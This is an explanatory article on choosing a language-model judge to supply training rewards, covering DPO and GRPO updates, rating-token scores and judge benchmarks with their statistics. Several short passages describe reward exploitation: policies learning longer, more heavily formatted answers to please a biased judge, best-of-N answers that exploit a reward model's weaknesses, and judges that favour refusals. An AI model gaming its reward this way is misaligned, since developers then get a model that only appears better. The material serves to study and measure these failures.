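# Choosing a language model as the judge that supplies training rewards

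## What does a language-model judge do in training?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other language models. Developers use judges to evaluate finished chatbots and to train new ones. In training, the judge's scores become the reward, the number that the training algorithm is designed to increase. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and each answer it samples during training is called a rollout.

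Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer, for example by comparing an arithmetic result with the known solution or running code against tests. But a program can't tell whether a condolence letter is tactful. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning on checkable answers has produced strong reasoning models but does not extend easily to tasks like writing that letter. For those tasks, developers still depend on human or AI preferences, which reach the policy through a reward model or a judge.

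### Judges and reward models

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, label the better answer in each pair, and train a model to output a single number per answer. The usual training rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, write as

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

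Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward. If one answer's reward is one point higher than the other's, the formula gives a 73% chance that the label favours that answer. A two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change them.

A judge gives its verdict in text or through tokens that stand for ratings. It works from written instructions, so a developer can change the standard by rewriting the prompt, whereas a reward model would need new preference data. An off-the-shelf chat model can therefore serve as a judge as soon as it is released. In practice, the distinction between judges and reward models is a little blurred. For example, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on another model's scores and also use the term "LLM-judge"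 for reward models.

### From scores to an update

Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes the basic loop, in which the policy generates answers to prompts, a second model (the judge) scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust the policy's parameters. Suppose the policy samples four answers to the prompt "Explain to a child why the moon changes shape", and the judge scores them 4.6, 4.1, 3.7 and 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two algorithms turn these scores into an update in quite different ways.

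Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a pair, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A common rule takes the highest-scoring rollout and the lowest-scoring one, here the 4.6 and the 2.0. Training then lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function of the Bradley-Terry model. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the frozen copy. The effect is to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. The scores themselves appear nowhere in the loss. If the judge had swapped the 4.1 and the 3.7, the update would have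 been identical.

Using a judge to pair the best answer with the worst seems to work well. Melikidze and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on pairs chosen by different rules, and measured the gain on four benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. Pairing the best and worst answers from a pool of 30 models raised the average score by 0.111, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Three other rules did slightly better, and all three were also designed to pick two answers that differed widely in quality.

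Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses every rollout. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of an earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO typically trains an extra network of about the policy's size to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO replaces that estimate with the average reward of the group. Each rollout $i$ receives an advantage, a measure of how much better it is than its peers:

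$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of rollouts for the prompt, and std is the standard deviation. The four scores above have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.98, so the advantages are 1.02, 0.51, 0.10 and −1.64. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the last answer less likely and those of the first three more likely, by very unequal amounts.

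A judge that scores every answer half a point too high does no harm, because the subtraction in this formula removes the half point. But if the judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The division also has a drawback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that includes Lambert's chapter, explains that it gives larger advantages to prompts whose rewards vary little. Suppose the judge gives four equally good answers 4.51, 4.50, 4.50 and 4.49. The advantages are then 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, about as large as in the moon example, although a difference of a hundredth of a point may be only noise in the judge's scores.

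### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric-based judging

In the moon example, the judge looks at one answer at a time. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls this pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers and the judge picks the better one. The survey uses the term listwise judging when there are more than two answers.

A judge that compares answers doesn't need to keep an absolute scale steady, but comparison introduces position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. The standard remedy that Li and colleagues describe is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments, and the number of pairs already grows quickly with the number of rollouts. Eight rollouts need eight pointwise judgments, while comparing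 every pair takes 28, or 56 with swapping. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on pointwise scores for this reason, since GRPO needs a reward for each rollout in the group.

Either form can include a rubric, a written statement of what counts as good. The simplest kind of rubric is the same for every question. For example, Melikidze and colleagues' prompt for instruction following defines a 1 as an irrelevant answer and a 5 as one that meets every requirement.

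Another kind is a checklist written for one prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, study this form on medical and scientific questions. Each criterion $c_k$ has a weight $w_k$, the judge returns true or false for each, and the reward is

$$r(x,o) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $o$ is the answer, $z_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for a true verdict and 0 otherwise. Imagine a question about chest pain with three criteria: the answer tells the user to call an ambulance (weight 5), it lists the warning signs (weight 3), and it invents a drug dosage (weight −4). An answer that does all three earns (5 + 3 − 4) / 8 = 0.5. The checklist makes each verdict narrower and easier to audit. It also multiplies the calls if the judge takes the criteria one by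 one, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the common practice, though a single call can cover the whole list. Their study also tries a 0–10 rating for each criterion in place of true or false.

### Reading a score from the rating tokens

A judge that answers with a whole number from 1 to 5 has only five grades to give, and language models lean towards the top ones. Two good answers will often both get a 5. Melikidze and colleagues avoid this by using the probabilities behind the digit. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Their method takes the logits $\ell_1$ to $\ell_5$ of the five digits, turns them into probabilities that sum to one, and computes the expected rating:

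$$s_{\text{aspect}}(y|x) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \cdot \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\ell_j}}$$

They do this separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, then average the four results.

A small example with invented probabilities shows the gain:

| Rating token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely digit | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 5 | 4.54 |
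| Answer B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 5 | 4.24 |

The expected rating for answer A is 2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.60 = 4.54, which is 0.30 higher than the other answer's. The most likely digit is 5 for both answers, so they would tie if the judge printed only that digit. Liu and colleagues compute their rewards in the same way, on a scale from 0 to 9.

Melikidze and colleagues compared expected ratings with printed digits, using a large judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, on 60,829 pairs of answers with a known preference. Expected ratings put the preferred answer ahead in 76.7% of pairs and never produced a tie. Printed digits put it ahead in 75.4% and tied in 14.7%. But expected ratings also put the wrong answer ahead in about 23% of pairs, compared with roughly 10% for printed digits, so most of the ties seem to have been resolved in favor of the wrong answer. On RewardBench 2,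 a benchmark for judges and reward models, the expected rating has a clearer lead, scoring 0.744 against 0.698 for the digit with the highest logit. The method reliably removes ties, but its benefit to accuracy depends on the test.

The method also works badly with a judge that writes out its reasoning before it rates. In 88% of cases in the same experiment, reasoning pushed practically all the probability onto one digit for every aspect of both answers. Ties came back, agreement with the known preferences fell to 73.5%, and speed dropped from about 12,000 samples an hour to about 800. The experiment measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, but Liu and colleagues, who went on to train policies, got higher-scoring ones from judges that reason.

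### Offline and online judging

In offline judging, the judge scores a fixed set of answers once, before training starts, and the developer stores the results. In online judging, it scores fresh rollouts from the current policy at every training step. DPO works with either, but GRPO needs an online judge because it samples its groups from the policy as it trains.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used a judge both offline and online. Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For the offline stage, 24 different models answered each of about 250,000 prompts, and Qwen3-235B-A22B rated about 6.2 million answers on four aspects, in a separate request for each. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each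 prompt became a DPO pair. For the online stage, the policy itself produced the answers, 12 per prompt for the smaller model and 8 for the larger, and a much smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, rated them on helpfulness alone. Xu and colleagues say they used a smaller judge and a single aspect to speed up training and shorten the wait for scores.

Judging speed matters much more online than offline. An offline judge can run for days on whatever machines are free, and several training runs can reuse its scores. An online judge delays training because each update has to wait for its scores. At each step, the smaller Apertus model answered 256 prompts 12 times each, so 3,072 rollouts had to be scored before the update. Xu and colleagues set aside 8 nodes for judging and 16 for training (a node is one server in a cluster, usually with four or eight accelerator chips). Liu and colleagues, whose judges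 wrote out their reasoning, used four nodes for judging and four for the policy.

An advantage of online judging is that the scored answers stay close to what the policy currently produces. *DeepSeekMath* compared online and offline versions of a simple method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. The online version, which used fresh samples, performed about as well as the offline one early in training and clearly better later, once the policy had moved away from its starting point. The mathematics problems had checkable answers, so the comparison isolates the value of fresh samples from the quality of judging.

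The online judge probably also has the harder task. In the offline Apertus data, 87% of the preferred answers scored 4.9 or more and 97% of the rejected ones scored below 2, because the answers came from models ranging from very weak to very strong. Twelve samples from a single policy are likely to be much closer in quality.

### The choice of a judge

Candidate judges differ in architecture as well as size. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. All the model's parameters must be held in memory, but only the active ones are used for a given token. Model names often include both the total and active counts. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active, about 9%. Mixtral-8x22B,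 an older model in the Apertus pool, has 141 billion in total and 39 billion active, or 28%. Qwen3.6-27B is dense, so it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token.

Before the online stage, Xu and colleagues compared three candidates: the 235-billion-parameter model, which took four nodes to run, and two smaller, newer models that fit on a single node. They had accuracy scores for each on three judge benchmarks, with separate results for subjects such as mathematics and safety. Most developers who need a judge similarly have several candidates, benchmark scores for each, and a limit on the hardware they can spare from training. They care about the quality of the resulting policy, but they learn it only after the training run. Benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to that quality, because Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate judgments did not always produce better policies.

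## What do the judge benchmarks measure?

A judge benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and answers, with labels that show which answer to each prompt is better. The judge scores or compares the answers, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which it agrees with the label. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a paper on imperfect rewards, defines accuracy for prompts that have one good answer $y^+$ and $K$ worse ones. The judge has to score the good answer above all the others:

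$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S} \mathbb{I}\left[r(x,y^+) > \max_{k}\, r(x,y_k^-)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of prompts and $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A judge that guesses at random picks the good answer with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is 50% for pairs and 25% when the good answer is one of four.

The benchmarks differ most in the source of their labels. Some record which answer people preferred, and others record which answer is correct. A judge can do well on one kind and badly on the other, because people sometimes prefer the more fluent answer even when it is wrong.

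### Human preferences

The practice of using language models as judges largely began with MT-Bench, in 2023. Experts compared two chatbots' answers to an open-ended request and voted for one or for a tie. An item might contain two drafts of a travel article, with an expert's vote for the livelier one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. Excluding ties, each judge agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 83.2%, and GPT-5.4, released almost two years later, scored 83.6%. MT-Bench scores are therefore little help in determining which of several recent models judges best.

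Disagreement among annotators also limits the scores. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that it caps accuracy on earlier preference datasets at 60% to 70%.

Chatbot Arena is a larger and more varied source of human labels. Users of the website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses votes from 6,120 people for the first half of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. An item might contain a Russian user's question about a spreadsheet, answers from Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and the user's vote. Developers can collect new votes at any time, which keeps the models and questions current.

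### Answers with a known flaw

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from pairs of answers in which one has a verifiable fault, such as a bug or a false statement. A typical coding item pairs a correct Python function with a buggy version. The other items cover ordinary chat, trick questions, mathematics and safety, and most come from existing datasets.

RewardBench is now mainly of historical interest. The best open model scored 89% in the original paper, and by May 2025 the leading models had passed 95%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, called it "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models, partly because some items reveal the answer. In the mathematics pairs, the good solutions put the final result in a box, while the bad ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a model could pass by recognising the format. GPT-4 also labelled the better answer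 in some of the harder chat pairs, which favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

Wang and colleagues recommended *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) as a replacement. It is designed to separate substance from style. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most items, and the two can differ by a single word. For example, Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition in the correct answer and quantum entanglement in the wrong one. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

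Each RM-Bench prompt has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. Normal accuracy covers the three in which both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and Hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer does. A leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6% on the Hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. The Hard score is useful for choosing a training judge because a policy can easily learn to write longer answers with more headings.

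The direct successor to RewardBench is RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe. It puts one good answer among three bad ones, and about 70% of its prompts come from real conversations that nobody had published before. Its six categories get their labels in different ways:

| Category | Prompts | What a good answer does | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
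| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | Two language models that had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right result | A majority vote among answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that it should decline | GPT-4o with a rubric |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question as the user wrote it | The bad answers respond to an altered prompt |
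| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | The benchmark's designers |

The Factuality score partly measures agreement with two other language models. In the Safety category, the good answer is always a refusal and the three bad ones comply, so a judge that favours refusals could score very well. RewardBench and RM-Bench also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, on which a judge loses points for preferring a refusal.

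The Ties category tests whether a judge treats equally good answers alike, with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether every correct colour outranks every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. Suppose a judge gives red 4.9, green 3.4 and brown 3.0. The order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is 1.5 points, while the gap between green and brown is only 0.4. In GRPO, such a judge would push the policy towards red even though green is equally correct.

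Malik and colleagues tested language-model judges with two prompts, one asking for the best of the four answers and one asking for a separate rating of each. They report the better result for each model, so a developer who needs pointwise scores should check which prompt produced the published figure.

### Objective correctness

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test judges on correctness alone, not preference. They took hard questions that come with an answer key or automatic tests, and sampled several answers to each from GPT-4o. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. A typical item is a competition mathematics problem with two worked solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

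Using GPT-4o to write the answers affects the difficulty. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Models seem to have particular trouble spotting their own mistakes.

Tan and colleagues showed judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random would score about 25%, and one that always picks the first answer would score zero. Norman and colleagues used a single order, so guessing would score 50% and their scores are not comparable with the original ones. In their tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with about 96% of the labels, and the weakest judge agreed with 64.5%. JudgeBench therefore still separates judges much better than MT-Bench, although the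 best judges have little room left to improve.

The second half of Preference Proxy Evaluations also uses correctness, but it resembles a training run more closely. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a single model and checked them automatically, for example by running programs against tests. For judges that compare pairs, they drew five pairs from each set of 32, each with one right and one wrong answer. Claude 3.5 picked the right answer in 86% of the mathematics pairs but only 54% of the coding pairs, barely better than guessing. For reward models, they also measured best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. If the quality of the chosen answer starts to fall as N grows, the reward model is giving its highest scores to answers that exploit its weaknesses.

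The following table compares the sizes and chance levels:

| Benchmark | Year | Size | Labels | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2023 | 2,391 comparisons | Experts' votes | 50% without ties |
| RewardBench | 2024 | 2,985 pairs | Existing datasets and manual checks | 50% |
| RM-Bench | 2024 | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Tests, answer keys and manual checks | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 2024 | 350 pairs | Tests and answer keys | 50% in one order, 25% in two |
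| Preference Proxy Evaluations, votes | 2024 | 16,038 pairs | Chatbot Arena users | 50% without ties |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 2024 | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | Automatic checks | 50% for pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | 2025 | 1,865 prompts, usually four answers each | Different for each category | 25%, except for Ties |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench remain in use, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026), but newer benchmarks test more than single answers. *RankJudge* (2026) presents a program that generates pairs of conversations, one of which is worse by design. The 21 frontier judges it ranks span nearly 1,200 Elo points, and a 400-point lead normally means odds of ten to one. Several open-weight models ranked above proprietary ones.

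### Averages and Cohen's kappa

A benchmark's headline score is usually an average over categories. RewardBench 2 uses a macro average, which gives each category the same weight whatever its size, so one prompt in the Ties category counts almost five times as much as one in Focus. Models with similar averages can also differ widely within categories. In Malik and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.2% and the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7%, but Gemini was 18 points ahead on precise instruction following and 13 points behind on factuality. A developer training a model to follow detailed instructions should give more weight to the score for precise instruction following than to the average.

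Raw agreement includes some agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Norman and colleagues prefer as the main figure, subtracts it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement $p_e$ is how often the judge's verdicts would match the labels if both were assigned at random in their observed proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For pairs in which each position is right half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, so $\kappa = 2p_o - 1$. An accuracy of 80% becomes a kappa of 0.60, and 95% becomes 0.90. In this case kappa doubles the differences in accuracy between judges but ranks them in the same order.

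Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa for every judge on every benchmark. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. The last column is a calculation from their figures, which shows the gap that the simple formula predicts:

| Benchmark | Average agreement | Average gap | Gap predicted for balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 38.6 | 16.9 |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 23.7 | 20.9 |
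| RewardBench | 91.2% | 10.2 | 8.8 |

On JudgeBench and RewardBench, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is close to what correcting for chance would produce. On MT-Bench it is more than twice as large, with 85% agreement corresponding to a kappa of about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute this to MT-Bench's three possible labels (first answer, second answer or tie), which they say put chance agreement at about one-third. But with chance agreement at one-third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78.

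The more likely reason is that the two measures treat ties differently. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. Suppose experts call 20 of 100 pairs a tie and split the rest evenly between the two answers, and the judge never declares a tie. If the judge agrees with the experts on 85% of the other 80 pairs, it matches 68 of the 100 labels. It would match 40 by chance, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.47. The low kappa on MT-Bench therefore seems to reflect mostly how judges handle close calls, rather than how often they choose the worse answer. This is still a weakness in a training judge, because preferring one of two answers that people find equally good adds noise to the reward.

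Kappa also depends heavily on the quality of the labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.87 on RewardBench, 0.65 on JudgeBench and 0.44 on MT-Bench. A newer study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), compared five judges with votes from Chatbot Arena. Haiku's kappa was only 0.27, the second-highest of the five, and the median was 0.22. Each label was one user's vote, and that user may have preferred an answer that most readers would consider worse. The study also recorded a tie whenever a judge contradicted itself after the answers swapped places. These ties could not match any label, because the study had excluded ties among the human votes.

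### Sampling error

Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these agreement scores, on the grounds that they ran every item in each benchmark. But a developer wants to know how a judge will do on new answers, and for that purpose the items are only a sample. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a judge scores 84% on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16 / 350}$, or about 2.0 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 80% to 88%.

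When two judges are compared, both scores have sampling error. If each judge were tested on a separate set of 350 pairs, the gap between their scores would need to exceed about 5.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Judges are normally tested on the same pairs, so only the pairs that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. The gap then needs to be about 3.3 points if those pairs make up 10% of the benchmark, or about 4.7 points if they make up 20%.

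In Norman and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.8% on JudgeBench and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1%, a difference of two or three pairs, which is no reason to choose one over the other. Claude Opus 4.6, at 95.6%, is clearly ahead of both. Gaps between scores within a single category must be much larger to be meaningful. On the 42 coding pairs, the standard error near 84% is 5.7 points, and a single pair changes the score by 2.4 points.

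Larger benchmarks help, but less than their item counts suggest. The nine RM-Bench comparisons for a prompt share the same content, so they provide much less information than nine separate prompts would. The small categories in RewardBench 2 add noise to its macro average. The standard error of Gemini 2.5 Flash's score is about 1.1 points, if Ties behaves like ordinary accuracy. The five best models in Malik and colleagues' paper score within 1.1 points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance.

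### Labels in a fixed position

The order in which a program presents the answers can make a judge's score meaningless. Norman and colleagues found that the standard loader for testing language-model judges on RewardBench puts every good answer first. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%, and a judge with a milder position bias would gain or lose points depending on which position it favours.

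If the good answer always comes first, a judge that picks it less than 100% of the time has a kappa of zero, because its observed and expected agreement are equal. For a judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time, both are 0.9. When Norman and colleagues randomised the position of the good answer for each item, the judges' kappas rose to between 0.62 and 0.90.

Randomising the order of the answers makes the average fair, but single verdicts stay biased. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time it saw the same MT-Bench pair in the same order, but changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the order was swapped. JudgeBench's original rule penalises this directly by counting contradictory verdicts as wrong.

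### Training on benchmark-like data

A judge may also score well because its training data resembled the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this contamination and says it usually happens by accident, when developers collect training text from the web. One way to detect it is to search the training prompts for runs of eight words that also occur in the benchmark.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, found that 5,402 prompts in the first version of their training data overlapped with RewardBench, where their model ranked first at the time. They reduced the overlap to 445 prompts and retrained their models. The new models scored slightly higher, so the overlap does not seem to have caused the good results in this case.

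Developers can also tune a model towards a benchmark without copying anything from it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models, which suggests that some developers had fitted their models to the first version. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) raise the same suspicion about newer reward models in *JuStRank*.

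Outsiders usually can't inspect a general chat model's training data, but they can compare the model's release date with the benchmark's. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes experiments that used only benchmarks released at most a month before the base model. Few candidates would meet that criterion on the benchmarks in the table above. Even RewardBench 2 has been public since 2025, so models released in late 2026 could have trained on it.

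### Where the errors fall

Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, not which answers benefit from its errors. Gera and colleagues distinguish a judge's accuracy on single answers from its ability to rank whole systems, such as competing chatbots. Suppose two judges each assess 100 answers from each of ten chatbots, and both are 90% accurate. If the first judge makes ten errors on each chatbot, overrating some answers and underrating others, its ranking of the chatbots will be roughly right. If the second overrates all 100 answers from one chatbot, it may rank that chatbot first even if it is weak.

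Gera and colleagues had 48 combinations of model and scoring method rate the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts. They compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The best judge reached 0.83. Most judges greatly overrated one system, Athene-70B, and often put it first. They also underrated an older version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. The judges that did best on RewardBench did not always rank systems best.

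Han and Kim's study shows that a judge can agree poorly with people on single votes and still rank systems almost as they do. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 on single votes but a tau of 0.89 when ranking nine systems. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.20 and a tau of 0.67. GPT-6 Luna scored low on both, with 0.05 and 0.17, and favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the human voters did.

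A judge's errors can favour a style of answer as well as a particular chatbot, so they can matter even in a training run, where there is only one policy to judge. If a judge overrates long answers, it pushes the policy towards longer answers in every group of rollouts, whereas random errors partly cancel out. Developers can look for such errors by splitting a judge's results by answer length, formatting and the model that wrote the answer, as RM-Bench does for style.

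## Does a judge that leads one benchmark lead the others?

Judges that lead one benchmark usually rank near the top of others, but the order below them can change a lot between benchmarks. A developer who picks a judge from a single leaderboard may therefore get one that does badly on other kinds of task.

### Rank changes across three benchmarks

The most detailed evidence comes from Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench in March and April 2026. They ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa. The table shows eight of the judges, with ranks recalculated from the published kappas:

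| Judge | MT-Bench rank (kappa) | JudgeBench rank (kappa) | RewardBench rank (kappa) | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 (0.511) | 2 (0.841) | 1 (0.898) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (0.489) | 1 (0.875) | 4 (0.879) | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 (0.486) | 13 (0.545) | 12 (0.826) | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 (0.465) | 20 (0.283) | 17 (0.769) | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 (0.447) | 10 (0.603) | 11 (0.830) | 1 |
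| GPT-oss 120B | 12 (0.441) | 6 (0.687) | 3 (0.880) | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 (0.440) | 8 (0.633) | 2 (0.886) | 11 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 (0.430) | 5 (0.715) | 10 (0.834) | 12 |

Eleven of the 21 judges move at least four places between two of the benchmarks. Norman and colleagues give the largest change as 15 places in their results, which matches the kappas, but as 14 in their abstract. They also write that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are in the top three on every benchmark. Gemini is, but Opus is fourth on RewardBench, 0.001 behind third place.

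Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as Kendall's tau. For $n$ judges without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that judge $i$ moves. Between MT-Bench and JudgeBench the squared moves add up to 766, of which Llama alone contributes 225, so the correlation is 0.50. It is 0.51 between MT-Bench and RewardBench, and 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench. In other words, two of the benchmarks rank the judges in much the same order, and MT-Bench is the odd one out.

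### Evidence that rankings carry over

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, report steadier rankings. They tested seven judges on six benchmarks: the same three, plus JudgeBench-Pro (an adversarial version of JudgeBench), LLMBar (instruction-following pairs) and their own JudgeREVA. Their measure of position robustness follows JudgeBench's original rule, which gives credit only when the judge picks the better answer in both orders. The correlation between two benchmarks' rankings on this measure averaged 0.87 over the 15 pairs of benchmarks and ranged from 0.71 to 1.00.

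The measure's name is a little misleading, because the measure is accuracy under a strict rule. A judge that picks the worse answer in both orders has no position bias on that pair but still gets no credit. The result therefore shows that general skill carries over, not only resistance to position bias. However, the comparison covered only seven judges, and correlations of 0.71 were not statistically significant. The perfect correlation was between JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, which share their source material.

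The correlation of 0.93 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench is harder to explain, because six of the seven judges also appear in Norman and colleagues' study, where their kappas on the same two benchmarks correlate at −0.6. Using agreement without ties instead of kappa only changes this to about −0.4, so ties are not the main reason for the difference. The six judges' agreement scores on MT-Bench lie within 3.2 points of each other, so differences in prompts and samples could easily have reordered them.

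Li and colleagues found less transfer for what they call content conditions, which test whether a judge notices a particular kind of error. To build JudgeREVA, they had GPT-4o plant one flaw in an answer: a made-up fact, a reversed piece of logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 92% of the made-up facts in a hard subset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 73%. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, Gemini scored 85% and Claude scored 79%.

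But a change of leader is weak evidence that content rankings transfer worse than position-robustness rankings. The correlation between the hard JudgeREVA subset and JudgeBench, calculated from Li and colleagues' published tables, is about 0.74 for factual errors, 0.75 for logical errors and 0.64 for position robustness. The contrast they draw may hold across all six benchmarks, but it does not appear in this pair.

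The strongest evidence that high scores carry over from one benchmark to another comes from reward models. Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models and tested them on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations. Correlations between benchmark scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, with the lowest between RewardBench 2 and the half of Preference Proxy Evaluations based on human votes. These models came from one team, so they probably differed mainly in overall quality. Off-the-shelf judges come from many developers with different training data and priorities, so their relative strengths may vary more across benchmarks.

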